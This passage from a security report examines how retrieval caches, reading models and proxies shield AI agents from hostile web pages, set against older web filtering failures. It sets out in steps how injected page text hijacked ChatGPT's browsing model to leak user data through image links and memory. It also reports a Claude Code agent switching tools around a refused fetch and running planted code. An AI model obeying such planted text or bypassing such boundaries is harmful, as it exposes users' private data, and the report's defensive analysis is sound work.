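It is unclear whether the hostile page came from OpenAI's cache or a live fetch, because the Cymulate report does not specify the search mode. Some evidence suggests the cache. The researchers say that Codex did not permit direct fetches by default and that the attacker's page had to be publicly indexed. A code change in OpenAI's *Codex SDK* also made cached mode the default on 14 January 2026, five weeks before the researchers reported the flaw.

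However, the researchers also describe the tool as querying a search engine and then accessing the pages in the results, which sounds more like live retrieval. The page would have come from the cache if they used a version of Codex that included the January change and kept the default settings, but they do not say which version they used or whether they had turned on live search.

Vaughan cites the attack when he explains the advantages of cached mode, but a faithful cached copy would have contained the same instructions. The attack also didn't need to contact the attacker's website until the planted file was running outside the sandbox. A cache could have prevented the attack only if the crawler had missed the page, or if OpenAI had detected and removed the instructions. More reliable fixes would be for Codex to ask before writing such a file, or to look for its helper program only in a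 trusted location.

### The price in freshness and lost functions

The most obvious drawback of a strict cache is that pages may be missing or outdated. OpenAI recommends offline search for stable research, but not for the latest information or for tasks that require a particular page. The cache may lack a page because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login, relies heavily on scripts or gets few visitors. A small council's bin calendar could easily be missing for one of these reasons. If the cache has no copy, the user has to paste the text or upload the document.

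OpenAI doesn't guarantee a refresh schedule for any page, and results may not show when the crawler copied the page. A resident who receives last year's collection day may therefore not be able to tell that the answer is old. For the same reason, OpenAI warns against using offline search as evidence of what a page contained at a given moment. This could make an injection harder to investigate, since the live page may have changed and the cached copy may have no date.

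Besides live browsing, Lockdown Mode disables agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT works through many sources to write a report. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and personal accounts lose features such as shopping agents. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode and aims it at people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, which restores the missing functions but removes the protection from that chat.

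Codex users can also lose the benefit of the cache less deliberately. Independent tests by rhyannonjoy, reported in *Key Findings for Codex's Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted*, showed that the search tool often returned extracts limited to about 200 words. To get the full page, Codex had to run a download command with additional network permission. That command contacts the website directly, bypassing the cache.

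OpenAI's Codex runs commands without network access by default and has to ask before using it. If a developer permanently enables access without turning on the separate network proxy, commands can contact any address. Asking each time is safer only if people consider the request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. If Codex users behave similarly, a cache that returns too little text may lead them to approve the live requests it was supposed to prevent.

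## Deployed reading models: reports of instructions passing through summaries

A strict cache can stop data from leaving but passes hostile text on unchanged. ChatGPT and Claude Code have tried to handle that text by having a second model read the page. Both apply the dual-model pattern only in part, because the second model sends its answer to the main model as free text.

### ChatGPT's browsing model

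*HackedGPT* (2025) describes seven flaws and attack techniques that the security company Tenable found in ChatGPT. Its researchers tested mostly GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks also worked on GPT-5.

The researchers inferred from ChatGPT's behaviour that it used a separate, less capable model to read web pages, and that this model had no access to the user's memories or conversation. The model's replies gave its name as SearchGPT. In one test, the user had a stored memory asking for emojis in every reply, but SearchGPT's replies did not follow it. ChatGPT sometimes passed on SearchGPT's answer unchanged and sometimes reworked it.

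Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes the isolation as "presumably intended" to reduce the risk from injections. It did keep private data away from SearchGPT, the model most exposed to attack, but SearchGPT was easy to hijack. The researchers put instructions in the comment section of their own blog, and SearchGPT followed them when a user asked for a summary of the post. An attacker could leave such a comment on a popular news site without breaking into it.

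The user did not have to name a page. The researchers built sites about obscure subjects, including a humorous one about their own team, the LLM Ninjas, and waited for search engines to index them. They used cloaking to show the injection only to SearchGPT, because Bing would be less likely to index a page that contained only the injection. After OpenAI's crawler picked up the change, a simple question about the team triggered the attack.

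Tenable does not make clear whether the hostile text came from a stored copy or from a new visit to the site, so the test doesn't show whether a cache would have helped. The unusual name probably made the attack easier, since few other sites would have competed for the top result.

### How the answer became an instruction

SearchGPT had no private data to steal, so the researchers used it to reach ChatGPT, which did. They called the technique conversation injection:

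1. The user asks ChatGPT to summarise a blog post.
2. SearchGPT reads the post, follows the attacker's comment and ends its summary with instructions for ChatGPT.
3. The summary enters the conversation as part of ChatGPT's own reply.
4. The user sends another message. ChatGPT rereads the conversation, follows the instructions and puts private information into the addresses of images.
5. The chat window loads the images, and the attacker's server receives the information.

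ChatGPT had no sign that a separate model, SearchGPT, had written the instructions in ChatGPT's earlier reply. The user would ordinarily have noticed them, but a display bug let SearchGPT hide part of its answer from the user but not from ChatGPT.

The last step also had to get past a check on links. ChatGPT tested most addresses before displaying them and left out those that failed, but it always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed sites, so every site in Bing's index had an address that ChatGPT would accept. These addresses were fixed and couldn't carry added data, so the researchers indexed one page per letter and had ChatGPT spell out the data, much as in the ZombieAgent attack.

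They combined these flaws into four demonstrations:

| Demonstration | What ChatGPT had to do | Shown with |
|---|---|---|
| A summary ends with a link to a malicious site | pass on the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| A blog comment leads to theft of private data | follow instructions in the conversation | GPT-5 |
| A question triggers an injection from an indexed site | pass on the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
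| An injection makes every later reply leak data | save the instruction in memory and keep following it | GPT-4o |

In the first and third demonstrations, controlling the reading model was enough to harm or at least mislead the user. The other two also required ChatGPT to comply. The attack on memory lasted longest, because deleting the hostile comment or closing the chat would not have removed the stored instruction.

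### What OpenAI fixed

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws. Its advisories on three of them record quite different outcomes:

| Flaw | Full report to OpenAI | Outcome in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Bing addresses pass the link check | 10 December 2024 | no fix |
| SearchGPT can plant instructions in memory | 30 December 2024 | no fix |
| A link to ChatGPT can submit a prompt when clicked | 15 April 2025 | fixed by 11 July 2025 |

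The third flaw did not involve the reading model. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI released a first fix to all users in April, but the problem persisted. The July fix also improved the link check, but this apparently did not stop the use of Bing addresses, because the demonstrations with GPT-5, released in August 2025, still relied on them.

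Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) credits similar research that others presented in 2024. When the full study came out in November 2025, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that OpenAI had patched some findings but other methods still worked.

OpenAI has since introduced the check on exact addresses that Embrace The Red discusses. The check avoids the weakness here, which was trusting whole domains, but it does not stop a reading model from passing instructions to the main model.

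### Claude Code's page reader

Claude Code reads web pages with a tool called WebFetch. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the main model gives the tool a URL and a question about the page. The tool fetches the page, converts HTML to Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links) and cuts it off at a fixed length. A small, fast model then answers the question, and for most fetches the main model receives only that answer. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" because the answer may leave out anything the question did not cover.

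Anthropic's newer documentation describes a further layer for users who sign in with a Claude account. The main model gives the address and question to a subagent, which has its own context window. The subagent calls WebFetch, reads the page and returns an answer. By default it runs on the current model in Anthropic's small Haiku series, or on the conversation's model if that one is unavailable.

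If the reader is an agent, it has at least one tool, the page fetcher, so a hostile page might make it open another address that includes part of the user's question. The user's permission rules still apply to the subagent's fetches. The request would reveal little if the question were "Which day is bin collection?", but more if it mentioned a customer's name or an unpublished project.

WebFetch also keeps each response for 15 minutes by default. This saves time when the main model queries a page again, but it hardly protects against hostile text, because the first fetch is live.

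Some text reaches the main model without a summary. Anthropic says the reader handles "most" fetches but doesn't specify the exceptions. Redirects also let a little text through. When an address redirects to a different website, WebFetch reports the new address to the main model instead of following it. The main model can then refuse to follow it, but it has already read an address whose wording the site's operator chose.

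Anthropic's security documentation lists these summaries among Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection. An earlier version stated more explicitly that they were meant to avoid "injecting potentially malicious prompts". The current version describes how the summaries work and adds that no system is completely immune.

Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, examined the tool from outside in October 2025. He argued that an attacker must first fool the small model and then fool the main model with text the small model has paraphrased. The prompt he published for the small model contains no instruction not to obey the page, although he believed it did. It instructs the model to answer concisely from the page's content and to limit each quotation to 125 characters. Its other rules concern quotation marks, legal comments and song lyrics.

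That quotation limit probably has more to do with copyright than security, and it gives little protection. A complete command can fit into 125 characters, and the limit does not apply to paraphrases. The limit is also only a request to the model, whereas ordinary code enforces the restricted answers described earlier by rejecting anything outside a fixed set.

### When the agent uses another tool

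The page reader can protect the main model only if the main model uses it. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 that began with a request to summarise a website. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the website refused WebFetch's request, so the agent, without being told to, fetched the content with a general download command instead. The agent then downloaded files from the site and, while working on them, ran code that Rehberger had planted.

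Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, with success rates from 60% to 80%. These results show that the attack is practical, but there were too few attempts to measure its reliability. Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

In this attack, the agent chose a series of reasonable-looking steps in an environment that the attacker had prepared, and no instructions passed through a summary. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first described it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had not followed any malicious instructions from the website. The important step for the page reader was the switch to another tool, which the website caused just by refusing a request.

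Claude Code was running in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions instead of the user. According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode was a convenience feature, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had already reported that the classifier misses about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent detected the attack and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so.

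Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access. Claude Code's page reader checks only pages fetched through one tool, so an agent with another route to the web can bypass it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that outside the sandbox, an agent allowed to run commands can still reach any address. The *Tools reference* suggests using a download command when the main model needs the unprocessed page.

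Agents often have reason to make this switch, even without an attacker. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) checked the rules that 35 well-known websites publish for automated visitors and found that 11 barred the program Claude uses to fetch pages for users. In his tests of Claude Code, most failures happened before any page text arrived. The sample was small and hand-picked, but refused fetches are evidently ordinary, and an agent that treats one as a technical obstacle may try to get around it.

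Developers can make the boundary harder to bypass. Anthropic lets them block particular commands, but these rules match commands as written and may miss other ways of doing the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox that restricts network access for stricter control. Even then, a rule that lets WebFetch open a domain normally lets sandboxed commands reach it too, so the agent could still download a raw page from an approved site. To make the reader compulsory, a developer would have to remove all other network access from the main agent, which would also prevent it from downloading software it needs.

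### When an inside source gets more trust

Anthropic warns of a related problem it calls multi-agent trust escalation. A subagent can isolate hostile content and return structured facts rather than raw text. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's output more than an ordinary tool result because it came from within the same system, the subagent becomes a new route for injection.

In conversation injection in ChatGPT, for example, the attacker's words began as a stranger's comment on a blog and ended up in the assistant's own reply. The experiments on browsing agents' reports and on compaction found similar changes in who appeared to have written the text, so the problem is not limited to one product.

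Claude Code's design differs in that the reader's answer reaches the main model as a tool result, not as the main model's own earlier words. That should make the answer's outside origin easier to recognise, provided the main model treats it with the same caution as a raw page. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code does not establish whether it does. Once the main model repeats the answer in a reply to the user, the distinction may disappear in Claude Code too.

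### Whether the separation is worth it

Keeping the user's data and tools away from the reading model improves security, especially if that model is small and easily vulnerable to prompt injection. However, its answer may influence the main model more than the hostile page would have.

Let p be the chance that the main model follows an injection in a raw page, q the chance that the reader passes the injection on, and r the chance that the main model follows it in the reader's answer. The reader lowers the risk of a harmful action when

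q × r < p

The following figures are invented, with p set at 2%:

| Reader passes it on (q) | Main model follows the answer (r) | Risk with the reader (q × r) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the main model is no more likely to follow instructions in the reader's answer than in the page, so the reader reduces the risk. In the third, it is five times as likely to follow them in the answer, so the reader increases the risk. A reader that passes on half the injections increases the risk whenever r is more than twice p. Shilkov is right that an attacker must fool two models, but the second may be easier to fool than it would be without the reader.

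None of the case reports provides these rates. Tenable showed that q and r were above zero for the ChatGPT models it attacked, but did not report how many attempts it made. Its researchers also didn't give the same hostile pages directly to ChatGPT, so they didn't measure p. Security researchers publish the attacks that work, so injections that the reading model drops go unreported. The demonstrations also used the researchers' own sites and accounts, so they don't show how often criminals have used these methods or how many people they have affected.

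A controlled test could measure the reader's effect by giving the same main model the same hostile pages with and without it. If the reader cut successful attacks from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 runs with the reader and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. They could also isolate the effect of the main model's trust in the source by presenting identical answers as a web result, as a subagent's report and as the main model's own earlier reply.

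Developers can limit the loss without waiting for that test. They can keep an untrusted label on the reader's answer and restrict its form, as FIDES does. Saxton recommends saving the page to a file and giving it to a subagent that can only read and search files. The subagent returns an exact quotation for each claim, and ordinary code confirms that the quotation appears in the saved text. This check would catch a collection day that the reader invented or changed by mistake, but not a false one that an attacker had written on the council's page, because the quotation would match.

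## The record of filtering proxies and shared caches on the older web

Long before AI agents existed, companies, schools and antivirus makers used filtering proxies to block malware and unwanted pages, and website owners used shared caches to deliver pages faster. Researchers have studied the side effects of both since at least 2007. These proxies and caches handled code and connections rather than instructions to a language model, but they sat between the user and the website, much as an intermediary now sits between an agent and the website, so some of their failures may recur.

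### How a filtering proxy reads encrypted traffic

HTTPS is meant to stop anyone between a browser and a website from reading or changing a page. It relies on TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection and makes the website prove its identity with a certificate. The browser accepts the certificate if a certificate authority on its trusted list has signed it.

A filter can't search for malware in traffic it can't read. Its maker or administrator therefore adds the filter's own certificate authority to the trusted list. Suppose an employee behind such a proxy opens the council's page:

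1. The browser asks for an encrypted connection to the council's website, and the proxy answers in the website's place.
2. The proxy creates a certificate in the council's name and signs it with its own authority. The browser accepts it.
3. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real website and should check the council's real certificate.
4. The proxy decrypts the page, inspects it, blocks or changes it if necessary, and encrypts it again for the browser.

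The browser can now verify only its connection to the proxy, not the proxy's connection to the website, according to *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a warning from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The employee depends on the proxy to check that connection properly in step 3. An agent that gets its pages from a retrieval provider is in much the same position, although the provider doesn't need to forge a certificate because the agent asked it for the page.

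### Weaker connections behind security products

Many products did step 3 badly. *Killed by Proxy* (de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, 2016) screened 55 antivirus and parental-control products for Windows and analysed the 14 that installed their own certificate authority. Twelve of these intercepted encrypted traffic, and all 14 weakened security in some way. Four let an attacker on the network impersonate websites immediately after installation, and two more did so once the user turned on filtering.

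Three of the parental-control products accepted nearly every invalid certificate in the tests. Two antivirus products still trusted DigiNotar, a certificate authority that the major browsers had dropped in 2011 after a security breach. One version of Kaspersky's antivirus accepted every certificate after its licence expired, and the expired licence also prevented it from downloading the fix. An early version of G DATA accepted all certificates, while a later version asked the user to approve every one, including valid ones.

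*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how common interception was. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a characteristic list of the encryption methods it supports. A proxy usually sends a different list, so a web server can detect interception when the list doesn't match the browser named in the request. The researchers examined 7.75 billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites. They graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the browser would have achieved alone.

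| Where they measured | Share intercepted | Intercepted connections made more secure | Made less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare | 10.9% | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |
| Shopping sites, company proxies only | not given | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection. The table uses the paper's detailed results, which don't match the higher figures its introduction gives for connections made less secure (97%, 32% and 54%). The Cloudflare interception rate, which covers only the United States, is the least certain because automated visitors often misreport their browser. Even so, it is well above the 0.2% and 0.4% that earlier studies found.

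In laboratory tests, 11 of 12 company proxies weakened connections with their default settings, and so did 18 of 20 products for personal computers. The one exception among the company proxies copied the browser's list of encryption methods instead of using its own.

Better settings would not have solved every problem. Browser makers had built in some extra checks, such as frequently updated lists of revoked certificates. These checks need the website's real certificate, which a browser behind a proxy never receives, and none of the products that Durumeric and colleagues tested performed the checks in the browser's place. Adding one of these products therefore removed those checks, much as one would expect from the end-to-end argument.

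### Superfish

One bad intermediary can affect many users. The US Federal Trade Commission (2017) charged that from August 2014 Lenovo sold laptops with Superfish's VisualDiscovery program preinstalled. The program showed pop-up adverts for products similar to those the user was looking at. To do this on encrypted pages, it intercepted connections on hundreds of thousands of laptops.

De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan explain that the software kit behind Superfish created a single certificate authority for every laptop and protected its signing key with the same easily cracked password. An attacker could extract the key from one laptop, sign a false certificate for a bank and use it against users of the others. Superfish's VisualDiscovery also failed to check websites' certificates adequately, so the browser could not warn its user about an impostor site.

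Lenovo settled with the commission and 32 states in 2017 and agreed to run an externally audited software security programme for 20 years. According to the complaint, Lenovo had missed the flaws because it did not assess the risks of other companies' software before installing it. A developer who adds another firm's page fetcher to an agent has the same duty to assess its risks first.

### Filters that made safe pages unsafe

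A proxy that changes pages can also introduce flaws into them. For *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires* (2008), Reis, Gribble and colleagues published a page with a script that compared the HTML reaching the browser with the HTML the server had sent. Over 20 days, technology news sites helped draw visitors from 50,171 internet addresses, and the page was changed on the way to 657 of them (1.3%).

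Internet providers appeared to have deliberately changed the page at only 46 of these addresses. About 70% of the changes came from software on the visitor's side, mostly pop-up and advert blockers. Malware affected three addresses, while proxies at 125 addresses left the page open to attack. The visitors were unusually technical, so they may have used more filtering software than most people.

Three ad-blocking products were vulnerable because they added a note containing the page's address to each page without neutralising special characters in the address. An attacker could write a link to a bank's real website with a script in a part of the address that the bank ignored. The ad blocker would copy the script into the bank's page, and the browser would run it as though the bank had written it. Reis and colleagues used this method to make a major bank's login form send the password elsewhere.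 The developers of the three products released fixes.

An anonymity service called The Cloak had a similar flaw. It fetched pages for its users and removed tags that might identify them. It replaced each deleted tag with a comment that explained the deletion and quoted the tag's name, and an attacker could put a script in that name. An AI sanitizer would make the same mistake if its report to the main model quoted the hostile text it had removed.

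The Cloak's operators fixed that flaw but had no plans to fix a deeper one. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages. Because The Cloak delivered every page from its own address, the browser treated them all as one website, and a hostile page could read the user's other pages. The operators advised users to have the service delete all scripts. An agent can similarly lose the distinction between websites when one tool returns text from many of them. Labels like those in FIDES restore it if the developer has applied them and the system enforces them.

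### How an attacker poisons a shared cache

A shared cache has to decide whether a new request is for a page it already holds. Requests differ in many unimportant details, so the cache compares only a few parts, typically the site's name and the page's address. These parts form the cache key. Kettle (2018), in *Practical Web Cache Poisoning*, showed how to attack websites through the parts that the cache ignores:

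1. The attacker requests the council's home page and adds a header naming the attacker's own server. The header is not part of the cache key.
2. The council's software uses the header to work out where the page's scripts are, and returns a page that loads a script from the attacker's server.
3. The cache stores this page under the normal key for the home page.
4. Everyone who asks for the home page receives the attacker's version until the copy expires.

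The council is an invented example, but Kettle found flaws of this kind on real websites. Without the cache, the mistake in step 2 would be nearly useless to an attacker, who has no reliable way to make other people's browsers send the extra header. Because the cache stored the reply to the attacker's own request, every visitor received it too.

Some caches also made attacks easy to time. One response from the software company Unity included its age, 174 seconds, and its lifetime, 1,800 seconds, so an attacker could wait the remaining 1,626 seconds and send the hostile request as the response expired. This is the predictable case in the earlier snapshot calculation. Another cache included the browser version in its key, so an attacker could target users of one version and perhaps escape the notice of the site's staff.

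Kettle also poisoned a cache from which Firefox fetched instructions for installing browser extensions. Tens of millions of browsers could have received his version. Firefox checked a digital signature on the instructions, which greatly limited the attack because he could not install a malicious extension. He could still have directed the browsers to an address of his choice, or replayed old instructions, since their signatures were genuine and the check did not detect that they were out of date.

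Mozilla fixed its systems in under 24 hours, while some other organisations did nothing for months. Cloudflare (2018) added protection for all its customers but still urged them to update their own servers, where the underlying flaw lay. By January 2019, there were documented cases of exploitation on production systems, according to *Web Cache Poisoning Vulnerabilities* (2019) from CERT-EU, the agency that handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions. Its *Security Advisory 2019-001* advised operators to disable caching where they could and otherwise to cache only static responses.

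The problem has persisted despite those fixes. Kettle's follow-up for PortSwigger, *Web Cache Entanglement*, described further ways to poison caches. *Web Cache Overflow* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit an imprecise cache key to fill a cache with redundant copies, which may cause it to discard legitimate pages. The paper recommends defining the key precisely rather than adding workarounds.

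Chen and colleagues found that AI services share fetched pages between customers, so a cache for agents also needs a precise key. If a provider's fetcher sent a site one customer's language or location but left it out of the key, the next customer would receive a page prepared for the first. An attacker could exploit this by requesting the page first. This is an inference from the older web, and no one has reported such a flaw in these services.

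### Cached errors and cached private pages

A cache can also make a page unavailable. *Your Cache Has Fallen* (Nguyen, Lo Iacono and Federrath, 2019) describes an attack in which someone sends a request with a fault that the cache ignores but that causes the website's server to return an error page. The cache stores the error page and serves it to everyone else who requests the original page. Among 15 caching systems, the researchers found that one proxy cache and five content delivery networks (caches spread across many locations) were vulnerable. A single request could block access to a website across a large region.

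Kovacs attributes the attack to two systems interpreting the same message differently, the same kind of mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham exploited. Cloudflare (2019) said most of its customers did not need to act, but it recommended changes for some who ran unpatched Microsoft server software.

For an agent, a missing page can be as harmful as an altered one. Zscaler's fake DeBank site fooled models only when the genuine site was absent. An attacker who got a cache to store an error page in place of the genuine site would create that condition.

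In the reverse failure, web cache deception, the cache stores a page it should never keep. The attacker persuades a logged-in user to open an address that looks like an image file to the cache but that the website treats as the user's account page. The cache stores the account page as though it were an image, and the attacker then opens the same address and reads it. *Cached and Confused* (2019) measured this problem across 295 popular sites and emphasises that it can occur even when the website and the cache are each configured correctly, if they interpret the address differently.

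One supplier's mistake can expose many customers. APNIC's *Web cache deception escalates* (2022) reports that a customer-support service with this flaw exposed 456 of its clients, and that three other providers put theirs at risk on a smaller scale. A retrieval provider whose crawler never logs in avoids storing account pages this way, but it would lose that protection if agents sent their users' login cookies through a shared cache.

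### Cloudbleed

Cloudflare caches pages and also rewrites them in transit, for instance to hide email addresses from the programs that collect them. In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, noticed that some pages from Cloudflare's servers contained fragments of other people's traffic, a flaw that became known as Cloudbleed.

Cloudflare's incident report (2017) traces the leak to its page-rewriting software, which moved through a page in memory and stopped when its position equalled the end of the page. If the page finished with an incomplete tag, the software could skip one place past the end, miss the stopping point and copy neighbouring memory into the page. That memory could hold cookies, login tokens and other data from requests to unrelated websites. Checking for a position at or beyond the end would have caught the error.

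The mistake had existed for years without leaking anything. The leak began when Cloudflare ran a replacement alongside the old software, because the replacement changed how page data reached the old software. Engineers had spent hours checking the replacement for security problems, and it had none.

In *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017), Cloudflare estimated that pages triggered the bug 1,242,071 times between September 2016 and February 2017. About half of these came in the last five days, after a change raised the number of affected sites from fewer than 180 to 6,457. A customer's data could leak even if the customer had no faulty pages and did not use the rewriting features, as long as the data was in memory next to a page that triggered the bug.

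Search engines then stored leaked data. Their crawlers made more than half of the requests that triggered the bug, and Cloudflare had to get more than 80,000 stored pages removed, which contained data from about 150 customers. In a sample, each leak contained an average of 0.44 cookies and 0.04 login tokens. If the sample was typical, the bug leaked roughly 550,000 cookies and 50,000 tokens, though many may have been harmless or duplicates.

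The sample contained no passwords, but it included only thousands of pages. If it had 3,000, for example, passwords could still have been in up to 0.1% of leaks, or about 1,200, at 95% confidence. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug, although its detailed logs covered only 1% of requests from the last ten days. Ormandy praised the technical account but said it "severely downplays the risk to customers" (Fortune, 2017). He thought other crawlers had probably collected leaked data without their operators realising.

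### How attackers get around filters

Many filters rely on blocklists of known hostile addresses, and a scanner has to recognise a site as hostile before adding it. Phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords, can stay off the list by cloaking, which means showing the scanner a harmless page. A site may recognise the scanner's network, wait for a mouse movement before showing the phishing page, or show it only when the link contains a code from the original email. Sites that show AI agents a separate page use the same technique.

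A filter on the user's own connection has an advantage here because it inspects the page that the site sent to that user. Likewise, a sanitizer on an agent's live fetch examines the text the agent is about to read, while an address check may rely on a crawler's earlier visit under another identity.

Attackers can also exploit the trust people place in a filter. Some email security services replace every link in a message with a link to their own server, which checks the destination when the recipient clicks. The new link shows the security company's domain and hides the real destination. An attacker who controls an account protected by such a service can send a hostile link through it, then copy the rewritten link into phishing emails. People and other filters may accept the link because they trust the company's domain, and it works until the service recognises the destination as hostile.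 The Bing addresses that passed ChatGPT's link check had the same weakness.

### What the intermediaries did well

These findings do not show that people would have been safer without filters. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan, like Durumeric and colleagues, tested how products handled encrypted connections and did not count the malware the products blocked. To exploit a weakened connection, an attacker also has to be positioned on the network, for example by controlling a public Wi-Fi point, whereas a malicious website can attack anyone who visits it. A household could therefore gain more security from the filter than it lost.

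There was little evidence of attacks through the weakened products either. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan searched an internet-wide scan from July 2015 for certificates signed by the 14 products' authorities, because finding any would suggest that someone had abused the products. They found one, but such a scan would miss an attack confined to a single Wi-Fi network.

Proxies also helped some users of outdated browsers. The detailed grades that Durumeric and colleagues give for Cloudflare's traffic make it possible to separate strong browsers from weak ones:

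| Browser's own security | Share of intercepted connections | Proxy improved the grade | Proxy lowered the grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal to a modern browser | 58.1% | not possible | 70% |
| Open to a known attack | 39.2% | 32% | 11% |
| Severely broken | 2.8% | 46% | not possible |

The proxy usually hurt users with modern browsers, but it helped users with old browsers more often than it hurt them. Sanitizers are similar in that they prevent many attacks on a weak main model but few on a strong one.

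Central control makes repairs fast. Cloudflare disabled the main cause of Cloudbleed worldwide 47 minutes after receiving the details and finished the fix in under seven hours, without customers having to install anything. It describes three months as usual for such a bug. A retrieval provider could remove a poisoned page for all its users at once, whereas agents that fetch pages live would depend on the website's owner to fix it.

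Remote browser isolation offers stronger protection against malicious code. It runs the web page on a separate computer and sends the user only a picture of it, or instructions for drawing it. Code that breaks into the browser damages a disposable machine instead of the user's own. The user can still believe a false message on the page and type in a password, so protecting against deception requires other defences.

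### Which failures carry over to agents

Better engineering can fix a missing certificate check or a faulty test for the end of a page. It cannot give a browser the certificate that a proxy has replaced, unless the proxy passes on the details. The older failures differ in how much they depend on position in the path:

| Failure on the older web | Origin | What helped | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
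| Proxy accepts false certificates | bug | proper checks and updates | fetcher accepts an impostor website |
| Browser cannot verify the website | position | little, unless the proxy passes on evidence | agent cannot compare the text with the page |
| Filter copies an attacker's text into a page | bug | neutralising special characters | sanitizer quotes what it removed |
| All websites appear to be one | position | deleting scripts | one tool returns text from many sources |
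| Cache stores the wrong reply | two systems disagree | precise keys, less caching | one customer's request shapes another's page |
| One customer's data leaks to others | bug, spread by sharing | a fast central fix | one user's questions appear in another's results |

Language models make some of these problems harder. A program that puts untrusted text into a web page can encode special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them as code. But a provider can copy the council's notice exactly, encode every character correctly, and still pass an instruction to a language model.

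This also limits how far remote browser isolation can help protect agents. The technique removes a page's code but keeps its meaning. That protects a computer from malicious software, but an agent can be attacked through the meaning itself. A reading model that passes on free text can therefore pass on the attack, so it does not protect an agent the way an isolated browser protects a computer.

A poisoned cache may harm a smaller share of AI agents than of browsers. A browser normally runs any planted script it receives, so a poisoned cache can harm nearly every visitor. At the 3.9% rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for plain text, a poisoned page that reached 1,000 agents would hijack about 39. But that average covers many models and injections. If all 1,000 agents used the same model for similar tasks, they would probably react alike, and an attacker who had practised on that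 model might hijack most of them.

Outdated filtering software could also cause trouble. In 2015, the antivirus maker BullGuard was still using a list of trusted authorities from 2009, although browsers had since updated theirs. A retrieval provider would repeat the mistake if it left an old sanitizer or reading model in front of a much newer main model, because the weaker system would control what the stronger one could read.

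## What the retrieval provider can see, change and get wrong

A retrieval provider's mistakes are harder to notice than a filtering proxy's, because someone whose agent reads the web through the provider usually sees only the agent's answer. An employee behind a filtering proxy can at least look at the web page, even if the proxy has changed it.

### What the user hands over

The resident who asks about bin collections depends on the provider in five ways:

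| What the provider controls | What can go wrong | Could the resident notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The queries | the provider stores or shares them | no |
| The choice of pages | it leaves out the best source or ranks it low | rarely, unless the resident searches elsewhere |
| The wording of the text | it alters, shortens or badly extracts the page | only by opening the page |
| The freshness of the text | it serves an old copy | sometimes, if the text contains a date |
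| The record of what it served | it keeps none, or an incomplete one | only if the agent saved its own copy |

Opening the page may not show whether the provider changed the wording, because its publisher may have edited it since, or the site may show people a different version from the one it sent the provider. Developers can rely less on the provider's records by saving every text the agent receives, but those copies don't show what the website originally sent.

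### Routers that rewrote commands

Nobody seems to have measured how often retrieval providers misbehave. The closest evidence concerns API routers, which receive every request an agent makes to a model and forward it to the company that provides the model. A router decrypts the traffic to do this, so it has access to the user's prompts, the pages the agent has read and any passwords they contain.

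Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought through online shops such as Taobao and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the model's replies. The researchers also sent credentials they were monitoring through the routers. Seventeen touched the planted Amazon cloud credentials, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

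The nine routers that inserted code make up about 2% of the sample, and the true share may be higher because some routers hid their behaviour. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one changed instructions only after 50 earlier requests, and another targeted only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking. The article includes no reply from any router's operator.

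Honest operators can also expose their customers. The researchers set up poorly secured relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses, and other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The relays handled 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex, which contained 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, Codex was running commands without asking the user. A developer normally chooses only the first router and cannot see the others in the chain. In March 2026, attackers also got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used router program, through a software package it depended on.

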